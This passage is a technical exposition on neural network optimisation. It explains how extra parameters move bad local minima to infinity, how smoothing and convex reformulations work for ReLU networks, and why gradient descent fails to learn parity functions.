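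NP-hardness does imply that bad local minima exist under an extra condition. Suppose that deciding whether the loss can reach a given target is NP-hard, and that every objective in the class has a local minimum with a short description that can be checked in polynomial time. If all local minima were global, such a minimum with a loss above the target would prove that the target is out of reach. Every "no" answer would then have a short certificate, which would imply NP = co-NP. So unless NP = co-NP, some objectives in the class have bad local minima.

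Network objectives may not meet this condition, because their minima can require irrational weights and may be intractable to check. Yun and colleagues' theorem makes the argument unnecessary for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons.

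## Can extra parameters remove every bad local minimum?

Between 2018 and 2020, three papers proved that a few parameters can be added to a training objective so that every local minimum of the new objective gives a global minimum of the old one. The theorems are correct and apply to almost any network, and the extra computation is negligible. But the added parameters don't make training easy, because they move the bad minima to infinity, where the definition of a local minimum doesn't cover them.

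### One extra neuron

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, consider networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. They add one neuron with an exponential activation and connect it directly to the input and the output. The output changes from f_θ(x) to

f_θ(x) + a·exp(w·x + b),

and the objective gains a penalty ca², with c > 0. They assume that some setting of the original network classifies every example correctly. They also need a smooth loss such as max(0, 1 − yf)³, which is zero once an example is on the right side of the boundary by a margin of 1.

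At every local minimum of the new objective, a = 0, so the added neuron contributes nothing. The original weights θ are then a global minimum of the original loss and classify every example correctly. This holds for any size, depth and activation of the original network. Liang and colleagues describe every network as "just a neuron away" from one with no bad local minima. Without the penalty, some datasets still produce bad local minima.

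Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2020), in *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*, extend the result to any differentiable convex loss, including squared loss and cross-entropy, and to networks with several outputs. They add one neuron per output and drop the assumption that the network can classify every example correctly.

The proof is short for a network with one output. Let rᵢ be the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. At a local minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero:

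(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b) + 2ca = 0

(a/n) Σᵢ rᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b) = 0.

Multiplying the upper equation by a and subtracting the lower one gives 2ca² = 0, so a = 0. The added neuron then contributes nothing to the network's output, so changing w doesn't affect the objective. Any small enough change to w therefore gives another local minimum, so the sum Σᵢ rᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b) is zero for all w in a small region. Exponentials with different xᵢ are linearly independent as functions of w, so if the inputs are distinct, every rᵢ is zero. Since the loss is convex, the network's output on each example then has the lowest possible loss, so θ is a global minimum.

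Training is NP-hard for many of the networks this theorem covers, so unless P = NP, there must be some obstacle to finding the new objective's local minima.

### The same trick without a network

The obstacle is easiest to see in a version by Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, which needs neither an extra neuron nor a network. Take any objective L(θ) whose lowest value is zero, and define

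L̃(θ, a, b) = L(θ)(1 + (aeᵇ − 1)²) + ca².

The derivatives with respect to the two new parameters are

∂L̃/∂a = 2L(aeᵇ − 1)eᵇ + 2ca

∂L̃/∂b = 2L(aeᵇ − 1)aeᵇ.

If ∂L̃/∂a and ∂L̃/∂b are both zero, then a·∂L̃/∂a − ∂L̃/∂b = 2ca² is also zero, so a = 0. The derivative with respect to a is then −2Leᵇ, which is zero only if L(θ) = 0. So at every critical point of L̃, including every local minimum, θ is a global minimum of L.

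Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi chose this formula because it resembles the results with added neurons. An even simpler formula, L(θ)(1 + e⁻ᵇ), works with a single extra parameter b. Its derivative with respect to b is −L(θ)e⁻ᵇ, which is zero only when L(θ) = 0.

### Where the bad minima went

Fix θ at a bad local minimum of L. For a given b, the best choice of a is Leᵇ/(Le²ᵇ + c), which leaves

L + cL/(Le²ᵇ + c).

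This expression falls as b grows, but only towards L. With L = c = 1, it is 1.5 at b = 0, about 1.018 at b = 2 and about 1.00005 at b = 5. A larger b always gives a slightly lower value, so no point is a local minimum. The bad minimum has become a minimum at infinity with the same loss.

The extra parameters don't help θ to escape either. The gradient of L̃ with respect to θ is

(1 + (aeᵇ − 1)²)∇L(θ),

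which is the old gradient multiplied by a number that is never less than 1. Gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of very small steps) therefore takes θ along exactly the same path as before, only faster, and into the same bad minimum.

Raising the earlier two-dip curve, q(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w, by about 0.305 makes its lowest value zero. From w = 0.5, gradient flow on the rewritten objective still moves w to the bad minimum near 0.96, and the objective levels off at about 0.60. The parameter b keeps growing, but more and more slowly. After a long time t, it is roughly ½ ln(4ct), so with c = 1 it is only about 7.6 at t = 1,000,000.

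The rewriting also doesn't lower the barrier between the minima. L̃(θ, a, b) is never lower than L(θ), so any path from the right-hand dip to the global minimum must still climb to at least 1.32, the height of the hump in the raised curve. The region around the old bad minimum is still a bad valley, but it now extends to infinity and has no lowest point.

Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi leave readers to decide whether removing minima in this way is "trivial, deep, or both". It is trivial as a training method, because θ ends up where it would have gone anyway. The formula is more useful as a counterexample, showing that an objective can have no saddle points and no bad local minima while gradient flow still fails from many starting points.

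### What the exponential neuron changes

An exponential neuron affects training more than the factor in L̃ does, because it changes the errors that drive the other weights. At a bad minimum of the original loss, the errors on different examples balance so that no small change to θ lowers the loss. The added neuron can upset this balance, so that a small change to θ does lower it.

Adding parameters can also fail, as Kawaguchi and Kaelbling show in their Theorem 4. When θ is held fixed at a point that is not a global minimum of the original loss, the new objective has no local minimum in the extra parameters. They conclude that if descent keeps moving towards a local minimum of the new objective, either θ approaches a global minimum of the original loss or the extra parameters grow without bound. In the same theorem, they show that some networks and datasets have a bad stationary point where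 the gradient with respect to θ is zero for all values of the extra parameters.

In one of their examples, the training set is a single point with target 1, and the network outputs 2, so the squared loss is 1. If the input is x = 0, setting a = −e⁻ᵗ and b = t makes the added neuron contribute exactly −1. This corrects the error and leaves only the penalty ce⁻²ᵗ. With c = 1 and t = 10, the new objective is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, although θ hasn't changed and the loss without the added neuron is still 1.

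The V-shaped data (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) show that this can happen even when the network could fit the data without the added neuron. Suppose both ReLU neurons are active on all three examples and together compute the line −x, which is correct at x = −1 and x = 0 but too low by 2 at x = 1. An exponential neuron with w = 5, b = 0 and a = 2e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.013 adds 2 at x = 1 and almost nothing at the other two points. With c = 1, the summed squared error plus the penalty is about 0.0004, and it tends to zero as w grows with a = 2e⁻ʷ. Removing the added neuron leaves a summed squared error of 4, six times the error at the original bad minimum. The theorem allows us to discard the neuron only at a local minimum, and this route contains none.

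Kawaguchi and Kaelbling suggest monitoring the size of the extra parameters and restarting from a random point when they grow too large. They tested this with a small image-recognition network on Semeion, a set of handwritten digits, and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The added neurons improved the final training loss on Semeion but made little difference on KMNIST, where the extra parameters grew too large and triggered restarts. The networks without added neurons were not restarted, so the comparison doesn't show how much random restarts alone would have helped.

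### Objectives with no local minimum at all

The proof for the added neurons also shows when the guarantee is empty. At a local minimum of the new objective, every rᵢ is zero, so the network fits the training data as well as any function could. (If the same input occurs with several labels, only the sum of the slopes for its copies must be zero, which means the network's output minimizes the total loss over those labels.) If the network can't fit the data this well, the new objective has no local minima and the theorem is vacuously true.

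This can happen even when the original problem is convex. Suppose the model is a single constant θ, and the data are a label of −1 at x = 0 and a label of 1 at x = 1. The summed squared error is (θ + 1)² + (θ − 1)² = 2θ² + 2, whose only minimum is 2, at θ = 0. No constant fits both labels, so adding an exponential neuron removes this global minimum and leaves an objective with no local minimum. The new objective can be made as close to zero as desired by setting θ = −1 and having the neuron supply the missing 2 at x = 1, as in the V-shaped example. But θ = −1 has a loss of 4 on the original problem, twice the minimum.

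With cross-entropy and unambiguous labels, the guarantee holds vacuously for every network because the new objective has no local minimum. A classifier can always lower its cross-entropy on an example by becoming more confident in the correct class, so rᵢ is never zero. For two classes with ordinary labels, the new objective can have a local minimum only if every training input occurs with both labels. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling acknowledge that their theorems hold vacuously when there is no local minimum, but their example is a "pathological" loss that decreases forever. They list cross-entropy among the common losses to which the main theorem applies.

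Sun and colleagues' survey restates the one-neuron theorem for the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) and adds the claim that the new objective has at least one local minimum. That added claim is false for a network with a trainable output bias and one training example, because the objective's slope with respect to that bias is never zero.

The formula of Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi has a similar gap. If the lowest value of L is above zero, L̃ has no critical points. Avoiding this by first subtracting the lowest value from L requires knowing that value. Even deciding whether L̃ has a local minimum is NP-hard, because if L is Nesterov's quartic for the puzzle about dividing stones into two equal piles, L̃ has a local minimum exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

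### Blocking the way to infinity

A penalty on every parameter, and not only on a, would stop descent from running off to infinity. But as with weight decay, such a penalty can create bad minima of its own. Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, find a class of networks and penalties for which it does no such harm, at least when one counts misclassified examples. They consider a network with one hidden layer and the activation max(0, z)², the square of ReLU. The penalty on neuron j, with output weight aⱼ, input weights wⱼ and bias bⱼ, is

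(λⱼ/3)(|aⱼ|³ + 2(‖wⱼ‖² + bⱼ²)^(3/2)).

The objective then grows without bound whenever any parameter does, so it has a lowest point and no downhill path leads to infinity. The theorem for n training examples also requires:

- at least n + 1 hidden neurons
- distinct inputs
- a loss such as the logistic loss
- penalty strengths λⱼ that are all below some threshold, which depends on the data, and lie outside a set of measure zero.

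Under these conditions, the network classifies every training example correctly at every local minimum.

The proof begins by showing that at every critical point, at least one neuron is idle, meaning all its weights are zero. If a neuron is active at a critical point, its penalty strength λⱼ must be an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the n slopes of the loss and the neuron's activation pattern. If all the neurons were active, n slopes would have to determine at least n + 1 separately chosen penalty strengths, which is impossible for almost every choice of those strengths.

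If the idle neuron's parameters all have size about δ, its output has size about δ³, because the activation squares its input and the output weight contributes another factor of δ. The penalty is also proportional to δ³. So at a local minimum, no setting of the idle neuron can reduce the loss by more than it increases the penalty. If the penalty is weak enough, this requires the slope of the loss to be small on every example, which means that every example is on the correct side of the boundary.

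Liang and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the penalised objective classifies all the examples correctly, but they point out that they don't prove it is a global minimum of that objective. The required width is also close to the smallest possible. For a network with m ≤ n neurons and the logistic loss, they construct data for which some local minimum misclassifies at least a fraction 1 − m/n of the n examples. With 100 examples and 50 neurons, that is at least half of them. They extend the positive result to a type of deep convolutional network, but the last hidden layer then needs more than n times as many neurons as there are inputs.

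Theorems that rule out bad local minima often leave open whether descent can diverge to infinity. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with the linear-network objective (xyz − 1)², which has no bad local minima. At x = −1/k, y = √k and z = 1/k, its value is (1 + k^(−3/2))². As k grows, y goes to infinity and the value decreases towards 1, which is above the minimum of 0.

Gradient flow can't follow that sequence. On (xyz − 1)², the squares x², y² and z² all change at the same rate, so the differences between them stay constant. If y grew without bound, x and z would too, and so would the loss. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the parameters stay bounded. Josz and Li (2023), in *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity*, use this kind of boundedness as one of the conditions that rule out bad minima at infinity. They stress that such minima can't be detected with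 the gradient and the Hessian, the usual tools for studying landscapes.

### Minima at infinity in ordinary networks

Minima at infinity also occur in unmodified networks. *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (2022) shows that three training examples are enough for a network with one sigmoid neuron and four parameters. The V-shaped data are one such dataset. This network's output either rises everywhere, falls everywhere or is constant. A rising function can at best approach the outputs ½, ½ and 1, which have a summed squared error of ½, but it can't reach them because its outputs at −1 and 0 must differ. The same is true of a falling function with the outputs reversed, and the best constant has an error of 2/3. The network can therefore bring its error arbitrarily close to ½ by making the sigmoid steeper, but no finite weights reach ½.

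In larger networks, even a perfect fit may exist only at infinity. Suppose that the target is x² and the activation is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. Two neurons and an output bias can compute

(4/ε²)(softplus(εx) + softplus(−εx) − 2 log 2) ≈ x² − ε²x⁴/24.

With ε = 0.1, the error at x = 1 is about 0.0004 and the output weights are 400. A smaller ε improves the fit but makes the output weights larger.

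Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, prove that for every polynomial target of degree two or more, given a large enough network and dataset, the loss can get as close to zero as desired but never equals zero. The result covers activations including sigmoid, tanh, softplus and GELU. They also prove that gradient flow for these networks either converges to a critical point or goes to infinity. For polynomial targets, it follows that once the loss is low enough, the parameters must go to infinity while the loss tends to zero. The result doesn't hold for ReLU, and a penalty on the squared weights guarantees that a global minimum exists. In experiments with stochastic gradient descent and other standard optimisers, Kranz and colleagues also saw the weights grow as the loss fell, including on MNIST digits.

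Growing weights are therefore not in themselves a sign of failure. But Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, find that some bad minima of wide sigmoid networks exist only in the limit of infinite weights.

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, describe a common route to infinity in ordinary networks. Two neurons develop nearly equal input weights, while their output weights grow without bound in opposite directions. Let the input weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length 1, and let the output weights be c/2 + α/(2ε) and c/2 − α/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the large output weights multiply a small difference between the two neurons, and their combined output approaches

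cσ(w·x) + α(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

The second term is a derivative of the neuron's output with respect to its weights. It acts as a gated linear unit, multiplying a linear function of the input by an input-dependent gate, σ′(w·x). A pair of ordinary neurons can compute this function only in the limit.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from standard random starts and found such channels with every target function they tried, more often when the target was rough. The channels appeared in networks with one, two and three hidden layers, sometimes in several layers at once. Losses in the channels were similar to those at finite local minima, so ending up in a channel seems no worse.

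There is no general proof that these channels all lead to minima at infinity. Martinelli and colleagues never saw the loss stop falling in a channel, even when they jumped ahead by repeatedly halving ε. They fully analysed one case with two neurons and four parameters, in which two channels end in local minima at infinity. One of these minima is the network's best solution.

A network in a channel may look throughout training as if it has reached a flat local minimum, because the slope along the channel shrinks in proportion to ε³ and the loss hardly changes. Meanwhile, the curvature in another direction grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η is stable only while the largest curvature is below 2/η, so it gets stuck when ε is still of order √η.

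The same limit applies to the parameter b in the rewritten objective L̃. The curvature with respect to a is about 2Le²ᵇ. With L = 1 and a step size of η = 0.01, this reaches 2/η at b ≈ 2.3, so a monitor that flags only very large parameters could miss the failure. A weight penalty can also stop progress along a channel, and in the four-parameter example even a small penalty keeps training from reaching the best solution.

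## Can smoothing or convex reformulation remove bad local minima?

Adding parameters leaves the original objective's barriers in place. Other methods replace the objective with a smoother or convex function whose minimum should lead to the original one. By the earlier hardness argument, unless P = NP, no method can give every objective in an NP-hard class a replacement that can be constructed efficiently, can be minimised easily and has a minimum that leads to the original one. The minimum of a smoothed objective usually doesn't lead to the original minimum, and exact convex forms usually take too much computation to construct.

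### Averaging over nearby points

Gaussian smoothing replaces f(x) with the average of f at random points around x:

F_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)],

where z is a standard Gaussian vector and σ sets the scale. Graduated optimisation, also called the continuation method, starts with σ large enough to leave a single minimum. It finds that minimum, lowers σ slightly, and restarts descent from the point it has just found, repeating this until σ reaches zero.

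This works on the two-dip curve q(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w. Up to a constant, its smoothed version is

w⁴ + (6σ² − 2)w² + 0.3w,

which is convex once σ is at least 0.58. At that scale the only minimum is near w = −0.42. As σ shrinks, the minimum moves left and ends at −1.04, the global minimum of q.

Smoothing also gives a slope to flat regions. The objective (1 − ReLU(w))² is flat for negative w, but after smoothing with any σ > 0 it has only one stationary point. This point is near −7 for σ = 3 and near 0.48 for σ = 1, and it approaches the correct value of 1 as σ goes to zero. But the slope can be tiny, since with σ = 1 it is about −0.15 at w = −1 and about −10⁻²³ at w = −10.

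### Following the wrong well

Graduated optimisation can fail when the best minimum is narrow. Take a function of one variable with two Gaussian-shaped wells, one of depth 1 and width 1 centred at 0, the other of depth 2 and width 0.1 centred at 4. The global minimum is in the narrow well. A formula that Mobahi and Fisher (2015) give in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation* shows that smoothing multiplies the depth of a well of width δ by

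δ/√(δ² + σ²).

At σ = 1, the wide well is still about 0.71 deep, but the narrow one has shrunk from a depth of 2 to 0.20. For very large σ, the single minimum lies near x = 0.67, much closer to the wide well. As σ falls, this minimum moves into the wide well and stays there, so the method returns a value of −1 even though the narrow well reaches −2.

In d dimensions, the shrinking factor is raised to the power d. With ten dimensions and σ = 1, the wide well's depth becomes about 0.03 and the narrow well's about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The narrow well would have to start about 330 million times as deep as the wide one to match it after smoothing. Smoothing at large scales therefore favours the well with the largest volume, which need not be the deepest.

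The average usually has no closed formula, so an algorithm has to estimate it from random samples. In ten dimensions with σ = 1, only about one sample in 10¹¹ lands within 0.1 of the narrow well's centre in every coordinate, even if the samples are centred on the well. Finding the well by sampling is therefore hard for the same reason as finding a dent in one of many cells.

### When graduated optimisation provably works

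Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, prove that the method reaches the global minimum under two conditions. They average over a ball of radius δ instead of a Gaussian, and halve δ in each round. For every δ > 0:

- Halving δ moves the minimiser of the smoothed function by at most δ/2.
- Within a distance of 3δ of its minimiser, the smoothed function is strongly convex, with curvature at least some fixed c > 0.

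Each round ends within δ/4 of the current minimiser, and the next minimiser is at most δ/2 from the current one, so the next round starts within 3δ/4 of its target. That starting point is inside the new convex region, which has radius 3δ/2. For a function with bounded slope, the algorithm comes within ε of the global minimum value in roughly 1/(c²ε²) noisy gradient steps. If it can observe only noisy function values, it needs roughly d²/(c²ε⁴) steps.

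These conditions rule out the two-well failure by assumption. In that failure, the lowest point of the smoothed function jumps from the wide well to the narrow one when δ falls below about 0.25. The jump has length 4, but the first condition allows only moves shorter than 0.25.

The second condition also excludes many neural networks. It must hold for arbitrarily small δ, so the global minimum can't have a flat direction. But rescaling ReLU neurons as described earlier leaves the output unchanged, so every global minimum with an active neuron lies on a curve of equally good points.

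Hazan and colleagues nevertheless tested the method on a ReLU network with 30 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often stalled in a narrow valley. In a plot along two directions, the valley was still visible at δ = 3 but had gone at δ = 7. Restarting from a stalled point with a large δ lowered the loss quickly but ended at a higher error than a small δ did. Starting at δ = 7 and then reducing δ gave a much better solution than ordinary training. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small network that the theorem doesn't cover.

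Hazan and colleagues asked whether a weaker condition would be enough. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) proposes one that allows the smoothed functions to be non-convex near their minimisers, provided that the stationary point there is unique. The narrow-well example defeats the purpose of this condition too, because following a unique nearby stationary point doesn't help if it leads to the wrong well.

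### Giving deep points more weight

The slope of F_σ is a plain average of the slopes of f at nearby points. *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) points out that competing basins therefore count equally, however deep they are. Several recent methods transform f before smoothing it, so that low values count for more.

One choice is to smooth e^(−f/λ), where a smaller λ gives more weight to low values of f. In the one-dimensional example with λ = 0.1, the narrow, deeper well has roughly 1,500 times the total weight of the wide one, so smoothing now favours it. In ten dimensions, the wide well again has more total weight unless λ is below about 0.04. Sampling remains a problem at any λ, because the extra weight has no effect until a sample lands in the narrow well.

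Yi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Sampling-Based Nonconvex Optimization through Diffusion-Style Smoothing*, show that several popular sampling methods in effect descend on this kind of smoothed objective. They prove that the convex region around the global minimum grows with the amount of smoothing, but so does their bound on the distance between the smoothed minimiser and the true one. Lowering the smoothing scale and λ together then gives convergence to the global minimum, but the proof assumes that f is strongly convex in a ball around that minimum and that nearly all the weight of e^(−f/λ) lies in the ball. They leave functions with several convex regions to future work.

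The new method did better than the alternatives in experiments but didn't solve the hardest problems. Rastrigin's function is a standard test with a regular grid of local minima and a lowest value of 0. With 200 variables, the new method reached a value of about 1,700, compared with about 3,650 for two established methods.

A second approach keeps the smoothing scale fixed. To maximise f, it smooths e^(θf) or f^θ. Xu (2025) shows that for large enough θ, all stationary points of the smoothed function lie close to the global maximum. *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (Jang, Cho et al., 2026) extends this result to other transformations and to noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and reduces the bound on the number of steps from order d⁴/ε² to order d²/ε².

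This bound doesn't contradict the lower bound for functions with a hidden dent, because it applies to the number of steps until the gradient is small, and a smoothed function can be almost flat far from its maximum. Jang and colleagues explain that a larger θ also makes gradient estimates noisier. In their one-dimensional test, exponential smoothing worked only for a narrow range of θ, while their own version worked over several orders of magnitude.

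### Gradient noise as smoothing

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a random batch of examples, so its gradient is the true one plus some noise ω. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, show that this noise has an effect similar to smoothing. Let y be the point that a noiseless step would reach. The noise moves the actual step to y − ηω, where η is the step size, and the algorithm computes its next gradient there. The expected value of the next y is therefore

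y − η∇E[f(y − ηω)].

On average, y descends on a version of f smoothed by noise of size ηω. A larger step size smooths f more, so shrinking the step size during training, as is common, resembles graduated optimisation.

Adding the ripple 0.1cos(20w) to w²/2 creates about a dozen bad local minima. Averaging the function over Gaussian noise in w with standard deviation 0.15 shrinks the ripple to about 1 per cent of its height, which makes the function convex. The smoothed function has its minimum at w = 0, but in the original function this point is a local maximum between two global minima. An algorithm that minimizes the smoothed function has to reduce the noise before it can settle into either one.

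Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the smoothed slope always points towards a point x\*. They prove that, with suitable step sizes and bounded noise, the algorithm gets close to x\* with probability at least 1/2 and then stays there for a long time. They note that x\* need not be the global minimum of f. In their experiments on modern networks, the assumption held along the training path. This supports their explanation of why training avoids sharp minima, but doesn't show that the path leads to a global minimum.

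Gradient noise is also less reliable than deliberate smoothing because it depends on the data. For example, it can't move the hidden weights if every hidden ReLU neuron is off for every example, whereas Gaussian smoothing of the weights would give them a nonzero gradient.

### The convex envelope

The convex envelope of f is the largest convex function that is nowhere above f. It has the same minimum value as f, and it has no bad local minima because it is convex. For q, the envelope replaces the hump with the straight line 0.3w between w = −1 and w = 1. Descent from the right-hand dip follows this line down to the global minimum.

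The convex envelope of f has the same minimum value as f, but it may also take that value at points where f does not. For example, the linear network with two weights v and w has the objective (1 − vw)², which is zero on both branches of the curve vw = 1. Every point of the plane lies on a segment between two points of this curve, so the envelope is zero everywhere. The objective has no bad local minima, but its envelope is useless for training because it is constant.

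The envelope is also hard to compute. Nesterov's quartic for the puzzle about dividing stones into two equal piles contains the term (1 − x₁)⁴. Replacing it with (1 − x₁²)² makes the quartic the same at x and −x, and its minimum is still zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The envelope is convex and has the same symmetry, so it is lowest at the origin, where its value equals the quartic's minimum. Evaluating the envelope at that single point would therefore tell us whether the puzzle has a solution, so even one evaluation is NP-hard.

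Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *On the Link between Gaussian Homotopy Continuation and Convex Envelopes*, connect the envelope to Gaussian smoothing. They start from an equation by Vese that gradually turns f into its envelope:

∂v/∂t = √(1 + ‖∇v‖²) · min(0, λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of v. The equation lowers v wherever it curves downwards in some direction and leaves the convex parts alone. It has no known closed-form solution. Mobahi and Fisher replace the minimum with a smooth approximation and show that, for functions close to zero, the best linear approximation to the result is the heat equation. Solving the heat equation amounts to Gaussian smoothing.

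This gives a reason to prefer Gaussian smoothing to other ways of simplifying f, but the approximation does not preserve the minimum value of f, which is the property that matters most here. Vese's equation only lowers humps, whereas the heat equation also fills in valleys. In the two-well example, the envelope keeps the minimum value of −2, while smoothing at σ = 1 raises the floor of the narrow well to about −0.2.

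### An exact convex form for ReLU networks

For one class of networks, there is an exact convex problem that a computer can write down. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer, squared loss and a penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Let X be the matrix of inputs, with one row per example, and let neuron j have input weights uⱼ and output weight αⱼ. The derivation combines three observations:

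1. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its output, and its penalty is lowest when ‖uⱼ‖ = |αⱼ|. The penalty is then β‖v‖, where v = |αⱼ|uⱼ.
2. If we fix the set of examples on which a neuron is active, its output is linear in v.
3. Two neurons with the same activation pattern and the same output sign can merge by adding their vectors. The output stays the same, and the penalty can't increase because ‖v + v′‖ ≤ ‖v‖ + ‖v′‖.

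One vector per pattern and sign is therefore enough. Let D₁, …, D_P be diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that represent all the possible patterns. The convex problem is to minimise

½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖),

subject to linear inequalities that keep each vᵢ and wᵢ consistent with its pattern. The vectors vᵢ stand for neurons with positive output weights and the wᵢ for neurons with negative ones. The penalty sets most of them to zero, and each of the others gives one neuron of an optimal network.

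For the V-shaped data (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), with a constant input to supply the hidden biases, the problem has six patterns and so 24 variables. When β is small, the solution has two neurons close to ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). This single problem replaces the 144 problems needed for the exact enumeration. It includes every pattern at once, so its size doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

The convex problem and the original training problem have the same minimum value if the network has at least m\* neurons. Here m\* is the number of neurons that the convex solution uses, which need not exceed n + 1 for n examples. For a narrower network, the convex problem gives only a lower bound on the original problem's minimum. The result is therefore compatible with Froese and Hertrich's proof that training is NP-hard with two inputs, which applies when the width is fixed in advance.

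The main cost is the number of patterns. If X has rank r, which is at most the number of inputs, then

P ≤ 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. With 1,000 examples, the bound grows as follows:

| Rank of the data | Activation patterns (at most) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 999,002 |
| 5 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 5 × 10²¹ |

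Each extra dimension lets a neuron's boundary tilt in another way, and for inputs in general position the bound is exact. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time by a multiple of d³r³(n/r)^(3r), which is polynomial in n for fixed r but exponential in r. They suggest that convolutional networks are a favourable case because a 3 × 3 filter has only nine inputs however large the image is, but with r = 9 the bound already grows as n^27.

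Pilanci and Ergen state that the exponential dependence on the dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP. However, the hardness result they cite is for networks with two neurons, so it doesn't directly apply to the wider networks their theorem covers.

A version that needs less computation samples some patterns at random and leaves out the rest. The smaller problem is still convex, and in Pilanci and Ergen's experiments it often gave better results than backpropagation. But its minimum is global only among networks that use the sampled patterns, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a global minimum of the original objective. Zimmermann and colleagues cite papers from 2022 and 2025 that use full convex reformulations to describe the original objective's stationary points as well as its optima.

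## Is training easy when there are no bad local minima?

Even if some method removed every bad local minimum from a training objective, gradient descent could still need exponentially many steps. The gradient may contain almost no information about the target, or the path to a lower loss may start at a saddle point so flat that descent hardly moves. Parity functions are the standard example of targets that gradient descent can't learn.

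### Easy for algebra, hard for descent

Let each of the d inputs be 1 or −1, and let S be a subset of the inputs. The parity function on S is the product of the inputs in S, so it equals −1 if an odd number of them are −1, and 1 otherwise. A learner that doesn't know S sees random examples labeled by this function and has to predict the labels of new ones.

This is easy for an algorithm that works with the examples directly. If we write 1 in place of each −1 and 0 in place of each 1, and let sᵢ be 1 if input i belongs to S and 0 otherwise, the label is the sum of the inputs in S, modulo 2. For example, if the three-input examples 110, 011 and 001 all have the label 1, then s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₃ = 1, so S consists of inputs 1 and 3. According to Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, this method needs only a number of random examples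 proportional to d. They also show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the parity on S exactly with one more neuron than S has inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used gradient descent to train ReLU networks with d inputs and 10d hidden neurons on randomly chosen parities. When d was around 30, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. The paper attributes this failure to uninformative gradients rather than to bad local minima or saddle points.

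### Why the gradients are nearly the same

Two different parities have zero correlation when all inputs are equally likely. For two inputs, the parities on {1}, on {2} and on both are:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying the first and third columns row by row gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, which add up to zero. The same happens for every pair of columns. In general, the product of two different parities is the parity on the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, which averages to zero.

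Now take half the squared error, averaged over all 2ᵈ inputs. For a network with output f and labels y, the gradient is

E[f∇f] − E[y∇f].

Only the second term depends on the labels. For each weight, it is the correlation between the labels and the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. But no function can correlate strongly with many parities, because its squared correlations with all 2ᵈ of them add up to the average of its square. For example, the majority vote of three inputs has a correlation of ½ with each input, −½ with the product of all three, and zero with the other four parities, so the squares add up to 1.

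If S is chosen at random, the part of the gradient that depends on S therefore has an average squared length of at most G²/2ᵈ, where G² is the average squared length of ∇f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this bound for any differentiable architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help unless its G is exponentially large. For d = 100, the informative part is typically about 10⁻¹⁵ times G, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. They also cite a similar result for periodic functions of v·x with an unknown vector v and smoothly distributed inputs, so the problem isn't limited to binary data.

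### Statistical queries

This observation becomes a lower bound in the statistical query model. An algorithm in this model submits a bounded function of an input and its label, and receives the average of that function over the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Full-batch gradient descent is an algorithm of this kind, because each component of the gradient is such an average and the computer's rounding introduces the error.

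Michael Kearns, who introduced the model, proved that such algorithms need either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance τ to learn an unknown parity. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a single query gives a noticeably different answer for at most about 1/τ² possible parities. With 100 inputs and τ = 10⁻⁶, that is 10¹² out of about 10³⁰ parities, so a search may need about 10¹⁸ queries.

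Unlike the NP-hardness of training, this bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) calls it unconditional because it limits the information an algorithm receives, not its computing time. The survey adds that no efficient algorithm of any kind is known when random errors flip some of the labels.

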